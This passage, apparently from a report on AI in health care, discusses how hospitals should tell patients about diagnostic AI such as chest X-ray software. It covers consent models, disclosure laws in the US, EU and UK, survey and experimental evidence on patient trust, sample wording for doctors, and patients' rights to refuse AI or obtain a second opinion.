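The WMA wants doctors to tell patients, where possible, what part AI plays in their care, in terms they can understand. Patients should learn about the limitations of AI systems and be able to dispute recommendations they think are wrong. But where "full technical comprehension is impractical", the WMA suggests that informed consent may extend to "consent for governance", in which patients would place justified trust in doctors, health institutions and regulators to protect their rights and safety.

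Something close to this can be real consent. People who donate blood samples to a biobank often agree to studies that nobody has designed yet, on the understanding that a committee will vet each one. They know roughly what they are agreeing to and who will vet the studies, and they can say no. Patients can also consent to an operation without understanding how the anaesthetic works.

The WMA's proposal lacks most of these features. It does not specify when the patient agrees or what happens if the patient declines. A patient in a public system cannot easily decline, since the same regulator and health service are responsible for every hospital within reach. Trust also differs from consent. The coughing patient could have excellent reasons to trust the NHS's checks on its software without having agreed to its use, or could agree to its use without trusting anyone.

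The problem the proposal is meant to solve is also partly imaginary. Consent requires the information that matters to a decision, and has never required technical understanding. For diagnostic AI, patients need to know what the software looks for, how often it is wrong, who checks it and what the alternatives are. A GP can explain that in a minute. If hospitals could use the phrase "consent for governance" to leave this out because neural networks are complicated, patients would be worse informed than before.

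Justified reliance would be a more honest name for the arrangement. Patients rely on institutions to vet scanners, drugs and the training of doctors. A public health service can justify this reliance through law, elections and open regulation, without each patient's agreement, but only if the vetting is good. The vetting of Epic's sepsis program was not good enough, as the program missed most cases when outsiders tested it.

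### Rules in force

As the technology writer Kurt Knutsson notes, no single US federal law requires broad disclosure of AI in health care, so the duty depends on the state. European rules depend on what the software does. The table shows whether each rule would require anyone to tell the coughing patient about the software.

| Rule | When patients must hear about AI | Does it cover an X-ray that a radiologist reads with AI? |
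|---|---|---|
| California, AB 3030 | When generative AI produces a message about their clinical information and no licensed clinician reviews it | No |
| Texas, SB 1188 | When a practitioner uses AI for diagnosis | Yes |
| EU, AI Act, Article 50 | When they interact directly with an AI system | No |
| Italy, Law 132 of 2025 | When anyone uses AI in their care | Yes |
| UK | No specific rule for diagnostic AI; data protection law requires general privacy information | Only through a privacy notice |

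Under the California law, which took effect in 2025, an unreviewed message must carry a disclaimer and tell the patient how to reach a human. The exemption for reviewed messages sensibly gives clinics a reason to have someone read what the software writes, but the law sets no standard for the review. If a doctor skims a generated letter and approves it, the clinic no longer has to tell the patient that software wrote it, even though skimming lets errors through.

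Texas goes further than California. Since September 2025, Texas practitioners who use AI for diagnosis have had to tell their patients and review the records that the AI creates. Since January 2026, a second Texas law, HB 149, has required providers to disclose the use of AI in relation to a health service or treatment by the date of the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Because HB 149 defines the disclosure in terms of people interacting with an AI system, it is unclear whether the law covers software that patients never encounter. Neither law requires clinics to obtain consent or explain how accurate the software is, so a clinic could probably comply by adding a line to the paperwork that patients sign on arrival.

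Under the EU's AI Act, patients must be told about AI only in some cases. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, the duty to tell people that they are dealing directly with AI has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers medical devices that converse with patients, such as symptom checkers, but not those that only read images. From December 2027, hospitals will also have to tell people when certain high-risk systems help to make decisions about them. This duty covers a list of sensitive uses, including emergency triage, but not software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The Act will therefore require developers of X-ray software to give hospitals detailed information, but will not require hospitals to inform patients.

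European data protection law fills part of the gap. Organizations must tell people about significant decisions that are wholly automated and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. The rule does not normally cover an X-ray that a radiologist reviews. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if a lender drew heavily on it. If a radiologist nearly always approved the software's marks, a patient could argue by analogy that the software had decided their case, though it is not yet certain that a court would agree.

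UK data protection law likewise distinguishes decisions with meaningful human involvement from those without it. NHS England's guidance treats AI largely as a question of information governance. Under the guidance, organizations should explain in their privacy information how they use patients' data, and a professional should make the final decision about care. Hospitals generally rely on implied consent to use a patient's records for that patient's own treatment. An NHS trust can follow all of this and still leave the coughing patient unaware of the software, because public information is the only one of the four forms it has to provide.

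### A graded scheme

Requiring informed consent for every use of AI would give patients too many forms, while disclosing AI use only on a website would hide decisions that matter to them. Mello and her colleagues reject disclosing every tool as impractical. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they also say it is likely to overwhelm patients and erode their trust.

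Stein and colleagues propose three tiers instead. Low-risk systems would need only a written notice. Intermediate-risk systems, such as software that records consultations, would need the patient's assent, a yes like the one a doctor gets before a physical examination. High-risk systems would need informed consent. A system moves to a higher tier if it is less reliable, if it handles sensitive data, or if clinicians are prone to approve its output without checking it.

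The last criterion is valuable because it considers what clinicians do, not just their formal authority. The use of reliability is open to Hatherley's objection, since a hospital should not ask patients to consent to software it has reason to think unreliable, except in a properly run trial. The assent tier also works only where patients can refuse without disrupting the service. If a patient refuses, a doctor can take notes by hand, but a radiology department cannot easily remove one patient's X-rays from a system that sorts them all.

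A public health service could combine these ideas in five levels, according to the part that the software plays.

| What the software does | Example | What the service owes the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Works in the background | Builds a clearer MRI image | Public information |
| Sets the order of cases | Moves an X-ray down the queue | Public information about how the order is set, and advice on what to do if symptoms get worse |
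| Advises a clinician who also reaches their own conclusion | Gives a second reading of an X-ray | Notification in the letter or report, and an explanation of the result |
| Deals directly with the patient | Asks about symptoms in an app | Notification at the start, a way to reach a person, and a statement of whether a clinician reviews the advice |
| Decides, with no real review by a clinician | Screens for diabetic eye disease | Informed consent beforehand, and an explanation of the result |

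The third level requires slightly more than the comparison with electrocardiograms would justify, since a doctor who has reached an independent conclusion deceives nobody by not mentioning the software. But a line in a letter is easy to add, lets patients ask questions and report faults, and spares the hospital from deciding in each case how much the software influenced the radiologist. The explanation matters more than the line about AI, so if the hospital has room for only one extra sentence, it should tell the patient with a cough that a normal X-ray does not rule out cancer and when to come back.

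At every level, doctors should answer a direct question about AI truthfully. They should also pass on anything they know about the software that is relevant to the patient, such as a lack of testing in people over 80.

The hospital should choose the level according to how the software is used in practice. If radiologists spend ten seconds on each X-ray that the software marks as normal, the software is making the decision, and a letter to the patient that calls it an adviser would be false. An app that sends someone to a pharmacy without a clinician's review does more than converse, and belongs at the highest level.

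Informed consent to autonomous diagnosis needs to cover what the software checks for and what it doesn't, how often it misses the disease, that no clinician will review the result, and what the alternatives are. For eye screening, a nurse could explain that the software checks only for damage from diabetes, that in its main trial it missed about one in eight people with more than mild disease, and that the patient can see a specialist instead but may wait longer. This kind of consent requires the service to keep a specialist available. If there is none, the patient can still choose between the software and no screening, and the nurse should say that this is the choice.

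## How telling patients about AI affects trust, and how to tell them

Most patients want to know when doctors use AI in their care, but in experiments people think less of a doctor who mentions it. A hospital that tells patients AI helped read their chest X-rays could therefore lose some of their trust. How much it loses seems to depend on what patients hear about the doctor's own part in the diagnosis.

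### What patients want to know

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026). Of these, 72% said it was extremely or very important for a doctor or other provider to tell them about using AI in their care, and only 7% thought it unimportant. Pew's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports whether the same people would accept AI for different healthcare tasks.

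| Task | Want to know about AI | Would accept AI alone | Would accept AI with a final human review | Would not accept AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing scans | 81% | 6% | 60% | 26% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 3% | 47% | 41% |
| Explaining laboratory results | 80% | 8% | 53% | 31% |
| Taking notes in an appointment | 72% | 13% | 56% | 23% |
| Ordering repeat prescriptions | 64% | 17% | 53% | 21% |
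| Booking an appointment | 56% | 29% | 44% | 18% |

People wanted to be told much more about AI than consent law would require providers to disclose. More than half wanted to know about AI that books appointments, which can hardly affect a medical decision. Some may have been expressing a sense of powerlessness, since 53% said they had little or no say in whether providers used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say.

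In the same survey, 47% expected AI to make the patient-doctor relationship worse and 10% expected AI to make it better. CNN's *Most Americans are uncomfortable with artificial intelligence in health care, survey finds* (2023) reported that 57% expected it to get worse in December 2022. The fall may mean little, because 22% of people in 2026 answered "not sure".

People's answers about AI in their care vary a great deal with the wording of the question. Pew Research Center found that 60% were uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment. Yet *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that in a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 adults, 56% were comfortable with AI making such decisions if their doctor could change them. Only 9% wanted AI to decide without a doctor's review. The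 West Health-Gallup question gave AI more power than Pew's did, so the doctor's ability to overrule it probably reassured people, though two separate surveys cannot prove this. Doctors underestimated how open patients were, as only 36% thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could overrule.

### Why so few patients know

When Pew asked Americans whether a provider had used AI in their care, 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% were unsure. AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 81% of doctors use AI. The two surveys measured different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that most doctors use AI without telling their patients.

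The AMA surveyed 1,692 American physicians in January and February. Its 81% figure for AI use combines 72% who used at least one of 17 kinds of AI with 9% who weren't sure which kinds their practice offered. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care. A doctor who does this outside appointments counts as a user, but patients seen later would be unlikely to say that the doctor had used AI on them. Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) asked people whether, to the best of their knowledge, any provider had ever used AI as part of their own care.

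The share of doctors who use AI also differs from the share of patients whose care involves it, since one radiologist may read X-rays for thousands of people. Software can also assess a patient without any doctor choosing to use it. Ashoo cites federal figures that 71% of American hospitals had predictive AI built into their patient records in 2024.

The gap between 16% and 81% therefore doesn't measure how much AI use is hidden from patients. The 46% who were unsure are better evidence that patients lack information. Awareness is growing slowly among older Americans. AARP (2026), an organisation for people over 50, found that 19% believed their providers used AI, up from 8% two years earlier. Awareness also varies with education. In Pew's survey, 25% of people with a postgraduate degree said a provider had used AI in their care, compared with 11% of those with no more than a high school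 education.

Doctors have some reason not to disclose that they use AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians using AI face peer skepticism* describes an experiment in which 276 clinicians judged doctors who relied on AI to be less competent than doctors who did not use it. Using AI only to verify a decision reduced this penalty but did not remove it. In the AMA's survey, doctors ranked seven kinds of regulation that might increase their trust in AI, placing clear liability rules first and disclosure rules last. This does not necessarily mean they opposed telling patients, because telling patients about a tool does not make it safer for a doctor to rely on.

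### What happens when doctors mention AI

Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, showed 1,030 American adults three mock advertisements each for family doctors. They randomly assigned each person to see either advertisements that all said the doctor used AI tools for diagnosis and treatment, or advertisements that all said the doctor never did.

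People rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. They were less willing to book an appointment or follow the doctor's treatment plan, and more inclined to seek a second opinion. After allowing for the other features of the advertisements that the researchers varied, the statement about AI explained about 4% of the variation in warmth ratings, 5% in competence ratings and 7% in willingness to book. These effects are small to moderate, and they were much the same whatever the doctor's age, sex or race.

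Advertisements are a poor guide to how patients would react in a consultation, because people knew almost nothing else about these doctors and one sentence about AI strongly influenced them. Most patients know more about their GP. Comparing doctors who used AI with doctors who promised never to use it may also have exaggerated the penalty, because that promise appeals to people who dislike AI. But an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found a similar result when the comparison was with doctors whose advertisements did not mention AI. According to the University of Würzburg, more than 1,200 people took part, and they thought less of doctors who used AI even for administration. The researchers called the effects "relatively small", according to Patient Care's *Study Sheds Light on Public Perception of Physicians Who Use AI* (2025).

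People rate AI's work lower partly because it is labelled as AI's, regardless of its quality. In an experiment at Duke University, people mildly preferred messages written by AI to those written by clinicians, but the preference shrank when they learned that AI was involved, according to HealthDay's *Adults Prefer Messages Written by AI in Communication With Doctors* (2025).

The evidence suggests that the problem will not disappear as a younger generation grows used to AI. In Reis and colleagues' experiment, the penalty was larger among people under 45 on every measure except second opinions, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Pew found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026, while among those over 64 it fell from 33% to 26%. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), 68% of adults under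 30 would be uncomfortable if their doctor used AI for diagnosis or treatment. Openness may also be falling among adults overall. In SSRS's *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI* (2026), 42% of adults were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024.

Disclosure can also change what patients say. Bartsch (2026), in *Study Reveals Dangerous Flaw in AI Symptom Checkers*, describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote reports of a headache or flu-like symptoms, believing that either a chatbot or a doctor would read them. The reports for the chatbot were shorter, with an average of 229 characters against 256, and less useful for judging how urgent the case was. People using the NHS App's triage tool might write more if they knew that a clinician would also read their answers, but nobody seems to have tested this.

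Evidence from real care is scarce. Merlo, Sparacino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship*, found 21 empirical studies on the subject, but only six involved AI in actual use. In most of the others, people gave opinions about AI in general. *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* is somewhat reassuring. It surveyed patients at one ear, nose and throat centre, who had slightly less confidence in a doctor supported by a language model than in a doctor alone, though the difference could be due to chance. They had much less confidence in the model by itself.

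### Silence, a notice or the doctor's own judgement

Patients can want to be told about AI and also think less of a doctor who uses it, without contradicting themselves. Someone may ask whether a builder uses subcontractors because they would rather the builder didn't. A loss of trust is therefore not in itself a reason against disclosure, and sometimes it is deserved, as when radiologists merely approve the software's marks. It does harm when it leads a patient to ignore a sound diagnosis, for example by putting off a CT scan of a real shadow on the lung.

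One option is not to tell patients that AI was used. The 2025 experiment with advertisements shows that not mentioning AI protects a doctor's reputation at first. But no participant later discovered that the doctor had used AI, so the experiment could not measure how such a discovery affects trust. In Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), two NHS patients describe feeling "violated" when they learned that their GP surgery had used software to record and summarise their appointments. Healthwatch, which represents patients in England, collected only 44 stories, all from people who chose to send them, so they cannot show how common this reaction is. A microphone in the consulting room is also more intrusive than software that reads an X-ray. But patients can now read their notes in the NHS App, so a hospital cannot assume that they will never find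 out it used AI.

The hospital, rather than the doctor, could tell patients about the AI in its letters or on its website. A notice that every radiologist there uses the software might protect individual doctors from losing trust, because it gives patients no reason to think less of any one of them. None of these experiments tested this. Patients may also not see the notice. One of the patients who felt violated pointed out that the surgery's website explained how to opt out, but nobody had mentioned this at the appointment.

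Researchers have tested a third reply, telling patients about AI together with the doctor's own judgement. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine being the patient in four eye consultations. In the first experiment, 489 people read about a doctor who worked without AI, one whose software highlighted features of the images, or one whose software also suggested a diagnosis. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the decision averaged 5.28 without AI and 5.37 with highlighting, but 5.00 when the software also suggested a diagnosis.

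The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied when the doctor saw the software's suggested diagnosis. Trust averaged 4.87 when the doctor looked at the images and the suggestion together, and 5.35 when the doctor stated an independent assessment before seeing the suggestion. The second figure was slightly above the 5.17 for a doctor without AI, a difference that chance could explain, so diagnostic AI no longer lowered trust when the doctor assessed the images first. In their comments, people worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, and one wanted doctors to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

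The consultations were imaginary, and the participants had an average age of 25. Every consultation also ended with a worrying result that called for action, which may be why people's willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed less than their trust. Schaffernak and colleagues suggest that disclosure might have a larger effect when the result is reassuring, as with the normal X-ray of the patient with the persistent cough, because people who feel uneasy about a diagnosis may still accept treatment to be on the safe side, but have no such reason to accept a reassuring result. Some doubt could even help the coughing patient, if it makes them come back when the cough continues.

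Of the three approaches, telling patients about the AI along with the doctor's own judgement has the best support, and a hospital can combine it with a notice. But the wording has to match how the hospital works. If radiologists see the software's mark before they look at the image, a GP cannot truthfully say that the radiologist made up their mind first.

### Time saved and attention given

After the 2025 experiment, the researchers advised doctors to explain why they use AI and how it benefits the patient, TechTarget reported. A common promise is that AI will give doctors more time with patients, and the evidence for this comes mainly from note-taking programs, known as AI scribes.

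Healthwatch cites a large study of AI scribes at nine NHS services in London. The study found that appointments became shorter, patients and doctors interacted more, and services could see more patients. The first two findings are compatible because a doctor who types less can give a patient more attention in less time.

Suppose a ten-minute appointment has six minutes of conversation and four of typing, and an AI scribe cuts the doctor's time on notes to one minute. If the clinic shortens the appointment to nine minutes, the patient gets eight minutes of conversation and the clinic gains a minute. If it shortens the appointment to seven minutes, the patient still gets six minutes of conversation and all the saved time goes to other people. The clinic could report that AI saves time in either case, but this patient gets more attention only in the first.

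Managers decide how the saved time is used, and at St George's Hospital it went to extra patients. Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI’s time savings will reach patients* (2026) reports that American doctors at a conference in November disagreed about whether patients would get the saved time, and that the debate was partly about how insurers and others pay for care. In the NHS, the waiting list puts similar pressure on how the time is used. The Nuffield Trust, a health research charity quoted by Healthwatch, says there is "very little understanding" of what the saved time makes possible. Merlo and colleagues' review includes one of the few studies of AI in actual use, which found no significant difference over time between practice with AI documentation and ordinary practice.

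A doctor who no longer has to type can give the patient full attention, but may still learn less than before if the AI scribe makes the patient hold back. In a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults for Healthwatch in April 2026, 48% said they would be comfortable with an AI scribe at a routine health check, but only 29% when discussing sexual health, 28% when discussing mental health and 23% when discussing domestic abuse. One patient who knew about the scribe felt watched and became self-conscious. Healthwatch sensibly wants clinicians to turn the scribe off when patients ask, but points out that some patients will not dare to ask.

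Checking the notes uses up some of the time the scribe saves. In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable if the clinician committed to checking what the scribe wrote. One patient, a healthcare professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had to get it corrected.

We can learn little from AI scribes about the chest X-ray, because software that helps read the X-ray saves time for a radiologist the patient never meets, and the GP's appointment stays just as short. A GP who wants to mention a benefit should choose one the patient gets, such as a faster result, if the hospital's figures support it.

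### Who tells the patient, and when

Patients should hear about the X-ray software twice. The hospital can mention the software when confirming the appointment, in a sentence such as "Our radiologists use a computer program to help them read X-rays." Healthwatch recommends the same timing for scribes, with a link to more information and a name to contact. This lets patients ask questions without taking up the GP's time.

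The second moment is when the patient gets the result. The GP is the right person to explain it, because the patient knows the GP and the GP will decide what to do about the cough. But the GP was not there when the radiologist read the X-ray, so the radiologist's report needs to state whether software was used, whether the radiologist reached a view before seeing its output, and whether any disagreement remains. Without these facts the GP can only guess, and a reassuring guess would be worse than saying nothing about AI.

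Many patients with normal X-rays get their results in a message and never discuss them with anyone. So the message has to contain the whole explanation, including when to come back, and a phone number for people who want to talk.

### What to say about the chest X-ray

The wording below is a starting point, and a hospital should try it on patients before adopting it. When the radiologist and the software agree that the X-ray is normal, the GP could say:

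> "Your X-ray looks normal. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in scans, checked it with the help of a computer program. Neither found anything to explain your cough. But X-rays can miss a small cancer. If you're still coughing in three weeks, please come back. If you cough up blood, call us straight away."

If the report confirms that a radiologist looked first, the GP can replace the second sentence with "A radiologist looked at it first, then compared their findings with the result from a computer program." Schaffernak and colleagues' results suggest that patients would find this more reassuring.

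Disagreement between a doctor and an AI is harder to explain, and it can make the doctor look bad. Shannon (2026), in *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*, reports a study in which people talked to a simulated doctor about managing stress, and the doctor seemed lazier when an AI disagreed. Schaffernak and colleagues cite a mock malpractice study in which members of the public were more forgiving of a doctor who had wrongly rejected the AI's advice if the doctor had first read the scan without AI.

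Patients who use AI themselves do not usually take its side. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, people whose own AI tool had disagreed with their doctor mostly asked for an explanation or saw another doctor. A GP can offer the explanation before the patient has to ask for it. Suppose the software has flagged a shadow that the radiologist thinks is probably a blood vessel, and some doubt remains:

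> "There's a small shadow on your X-ray. The radiologist thinks it's probably a blood vessel, but the computer program marked it as a possible problem, and we can't be sure from this picture. A CT scan would show us more. It uses some radiation, and it sometimes finds harmless things that lead to more tests. Because you've smoked for years, I'd have the scan. How do you feel about that?"

With this wording, the GP tells the patient about the uncertainty, makes a recommendation and explains the reason for it. The GP doesn't ask the patient to decide whether the radiologist or the software is right, which the patient has no way of judging.

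In the third situation, the software and the radiologist both marked the X-ray as normal, and six months later a scan shows lung cancer. NHS trusts in England have a legal duty to tell patients about serious mistakes of this kind and to apologise. A hospital doctor who will be involved in the patient's treatment should do it in person, after the patient has had time to take in the diagnosis:

> "There's something else you need to know. In March we told you your X-ray was normal. We've looked at it again, and there was a sign of the cancer on it. The computer program missed it and so did our radiologist. I'm very sorry. We don't know yet whether finding it then would have changed your treatment. The hospital is looking into what happened, and I'll ring you on Friday to tell you how far we've got. You can also complain or get independent advice, and I'll give you the details."

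The doctor says "we" because the hospital chose the software and employs the radiologist. Saying "the computer got it wrong" would be partly true, but it would leave the patient with nobody to hold responsible. The doctor should still mention the software, since the patient may want to claim against its developer. If experts think a careful radiologist could easily have missed the sign, the doctor should say so once the review is complete, not in the apology.

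### Plain words and other languages

One person told Healthwatch that their father had misunderstood an explanation of an AI scribe and thought another doctor would be joining the conversation. Ministers risk the same confusion when they call X-ray software a "second pair of eyes", because a patient could reasonably think two people had looked at the X-ray. The term "computer program" is harder to mistake for a person than "AI assistant".

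Numbers need similar care. If a hospital knows how often its normal results turn out to be wrong, "about 1 in 80 people with a result like yours" is easier to follow than "1.2%". The GP can then ask the patient to explain in their own words what they will do if the cough continues. If the patient answers "nothing, the X-ray was clear", they haven't understood that they should come back, which could save their life. A signed form or a delivered letter would not reveal this misunderstanding.

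The hospital can prepare much of this in advance for patients who speak another language. The notice and the message about a normal result are nearly the same for everyone, so a qualified translator can check them once in each of the main local languages. Recordings would help people who cannot read well in any language.

When a doctor and patient don't share a language, conversations about a disagreement or a mistake need a professional interpreter, because each one is different. In Pew's survey, 78% of Americans were open to AI translating for patients, though two-thirds of those wanted a human to do a final review. In the AMA's survey, 18% of doctors already used AI translation. AI translation may be much better than nothing in an emergency, but if it turns "this does not rule out cancer" into "this rules out cancer", neither the doctor nor the patient will notice. An interpreter can also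 see that the patient looks puzzled and stop to ask why.

Some patients who speak the doctor's language also need help communicating. One patient with a communication disability told Healthwatch that AI-generated notes did not reflect what they had meant to say, and that GPs had ignored two letters from a speech and language therapist about their needs. This patient needed the surgery to read the letters and allow a longer appointment, and better wording about AI would not have helped much.

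## Refusing AI and asking for a human doctor

The patient with the persistent cough reads in the appointment letter that radiologists use a computer program, and tells the GP, "I'd rather a doctor did it." The patient could be asking for any of four things, some of which a hospital can grant much more easily than others.

### Four requests

The patient may want to refuse AI altogether, so that no software analyses the X-ray. They may accept the software but want human review, in which a clinician checks its result and can change it. They may want a second opinion without AI, from a doctor who reads the X-ray without seeing the software's output. Or they may want to contest a result by saying why they think it is wrong and getting an answer.

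Ministers in England have already promised human review of every diagnosis, but a radiologist who confirms an AI's mark in ten seconds has barely reviewed the diagnosis. Patients can contest a result without objecting to AI. For example, a patient who is still coughing after a normal X-ray would have the same reason to question the result if a radiologist had read it unaided. In a human-only assessment, a doctor makes the diagnosis without AI output at the patient's request. This can replace the AI-assisted reading for a patient who refuses AI, or follow it as a second opinion.

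Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, distinguish refusing a doctor's use of language models in one's own care from asking a hospital to run a separate service without them. They find the first claim stronger, especially where privacy is at stake, because the second requires staff, time and equipment. The two are hard to separate for an X-ray, because if the software normally saves the radiologist time, refusing it also requires extra staff time.

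They advise asking what worries the patient. If the coughing patient fears that a company will keep the image, the hospital may be able to rule that out. If the fear is that the radiologist will go along with the software, the radiologist can record an opinion before seeing the software's mark. Only a patient who objects to any AI involvement needs a human-only assessment.

### The case for a right to refuse

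In 2020 two Danish philosophers, Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, argued that patients should have a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. They gave three reasons:

- Doctors help patients to form their own preferences and values and to act on them.
- AI systems can be biased, and they are opaque.
- Patients can have rational concerns about what AI in health care will do to society.

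Ploug and Holm (2023) explain in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* that a right to refuse AI would let a patient insist that doctors alone make the diagnosis, but not demand that the hospital avoid all equipment containing AI. They now think the best justification for this right is political. A patient who believes that AI will leave the next generation without doctors who can read a scan could refuse for that reason, even if the software is accurate. The concern must be rational and satisfy the conditions of "public reason", which roughly means that it appeals to considerations other citizens could accept.

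Iñigo de Miguel Beriain, of the University of the Basque Country, replied the same year. He agreed that patients should have the right, but objected to making it depend on a rational concern, because somebody would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. For example, if a hospital accepted a refusal from a patient who feared for radiologists' jobs but rejected one from a patient who believed that no machine should judge a human body, it would be ruling on the second patient's faith. He based the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism instead, so patients would not have to defend their reasons.

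A right to refuse AI is easier to claim if patients don't need a good reason, so its limits matter more. De Miguel Beriain proposed three limits. Patients could not use the right to make a doctor harm them unnecessarily or give them futile treatment. They also could not use it if it would cost too much or deprive other patients of adequate care.

Doctors should not vet patients' beliefs. They do not ask a Jehovah's Witness to prove that refusing a blood transfusion is rational. But unlike a transfusion, software that reads an X-ray does not enter the patient's body. Autonomy gives people a strong claim to stop what others do to them and a much weaker one to choose how a professional works. English law seems to make the same distinction. According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, NHS patients can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI,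 but it is less clear that they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse slides of their tissue. The law has generally left the choice of tests and methods to professionals.

### How the reasons hold up in a national programme

When Ploug and Holm wrote in 2020, patients could more easily imagine a hospital without AI. AI now helps to read chest X-rays in many English hospitals and to build the images in many NHS scanners. Using AI in a scanner doesn't breach the right that Ploug and Holm describe, because building an image is not making a diagnosis. Software that sorts the queue by who looks ill is harder to classify, because it doesn't diagnose anyone but does determine when each patient gets a diagnosis.

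Patients form their preferences partly by talking with a doctor. This is a poor reason to refuse X-ray software, because a patient who has an X-ray for a cough never meets the radiologist and can still discuss what to do next with the GP. It is a better reason to refuse a triage app that steers patients away from the GP, because they may then never have that conversation.

Bias is a good reason to refuse AI when there is no good evidence that the software works for people like the patient. Temsah and colleagues point out that patients from groups poorly represented in a model's test data may be responding sensibly to uncertainty when they refuse it. But the health service should deal with this problem itself instead of leaving it to patients, as Hatherley argued about unsafe software. Once good tests show that the software works for people like the patient, bias and opacity give the patient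 little reason to prefer a doctor, who may also be biased and cannot always explain what they saw.

A national programme makes the concern about society more serious and a refusal less effective. One patient's refusal will not change a contract that covers every trust. Voting and campaigning are better ways to influence a public service, and they take no radiologist's time. But refusals, unlike votes, can give hospitals a continuing reason to employ people who can read X-rays unaided. In a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, many respondents thought patients should be able to reject AI, even unwisely, but one asked how anyone could do so if AI became the standard and radiologists were deskilled or unavailable. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only if there is a clinically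 reasonable alternative.

### Why a second opinion may protect patients better

By 2023 Ploug and Holm had come to think that a right to a second opinion protects patients from misdiagnosis better than a right to refuse AI. A patient who refuses AI avoids its errors but does nothing to correct them, and also loses its benefits. As AI improves, those benefits will tempt more people to give up the right to refuse. A second opinion lets a patient have both the AI reading and a check on it.

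They also argue that patients need this more with AI than with doctors. A program that does not change between updates gives the same output for the same image, so running it again is pointless, whereas a radiologist who looks again may notice something they missed. And if doctors rely on the software, the patient may never have had an independent human opinion.

They also do not think the second opinion has to come from a doctor. Another AI system could provide it more cheaply, if it were independent of the first, and they expect that some services may eventually offer only AI second opinions. They do not define what would count as independent, which is a serious gap because similar programs can make the same mistakes.

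The same paper also argues that if AI alone becomes more accurate than doctors, patients should be able to have its diagnosis even when no doctor can explain it. This follows from the same concern for patients' choices, and it would be odd for a health service to let patients refuse the software but never the doctor's review of it.

Ploug and Holm still support a right to refuse AI. Holm (2024) listed "human only" care in a lecture, alongside rights to a second opinion and to contest a result. In 2025, Ploug, Holm and three colleagues proposed a right to refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without consent, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*. Such screening could include software that searches people's social media posts for signs of depression. This kind of refusal is the easiest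 to grant because nobody has to do the work instead.

### What official texts grant

The World Medical Association's *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) says that patients should keep the right, "where feasible", to refuse AI and request human-only assessment. It does not specify who decides what is feasible, so a hospital could deny patients this right by employing too few radiologists. Where AI is too embedded in care for patients to refuse it, the WMA wants their data to remain anonymous and untraceable. That might reassure patients who worry about a company keeping their records, but it does not help those who want a doctor's judgement. A hospital also cannot make an X-ray untraceable while it still needs to send the patient the result.

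The Council of Europe report, which does not bind hospitals, says that patients need to be able to accept or refuse AI in their care, including by seeking a second opinion without it "where possible". It gives most weight to cases where the risk to the patient is high, which is sensible because a second opinion matters more for a possible cancer than for a sprained wrist.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is binding and gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) examines whether patients could use this right to refuse AI. A cancer diagnosis is clearly significant, and the EU's Court of Justice interprets "decision" broadly enough to include a score, but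 the requirement that the decision be based "solely" on automated processing is harder to meet.

European data protection authorities say that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful. The person must be competent to make the decision and have the authority to change it. A radiologist who studies the X-ray, considers the software's mark and is free to reject it meets this standard, so the diagnosis is not solely automated. The coughing patient therefore has no right under Article 22 to refuse the software, however much it influenced the radiologist.

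A radiologist who confirms every mark the software makes in ten seconds might not count as making the decision. In the 2023 credit-scoring case, the score counted as the decision because a low one almost always led the bank to refuse the loan. A patient making the same argument about a hospital's radiologists would need to show more than frequent agreement with the software, because careful radiologists would also agree with good software most of the time. The patient would also need evidence of how long the radiologists looked and whether they caught the errors they should have caught. Van Kolfschooten expects the answer to depend on the individual case.

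Even where Article 22 applies, it does not guarantee patients a human doctor from the start. A health service can still make automated decisions with the patient's explicit consent, or under a law that serves the public interest. A patient who has consented can ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, but only after the software has made it. Van Kolfschooten adds that the GDPR does not clearly require a human to settle the dispute. The AI Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions does not cover medical devices.

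The table compares what the three texts offer for each request.

| Request | World Medical Association | Council of Europe | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
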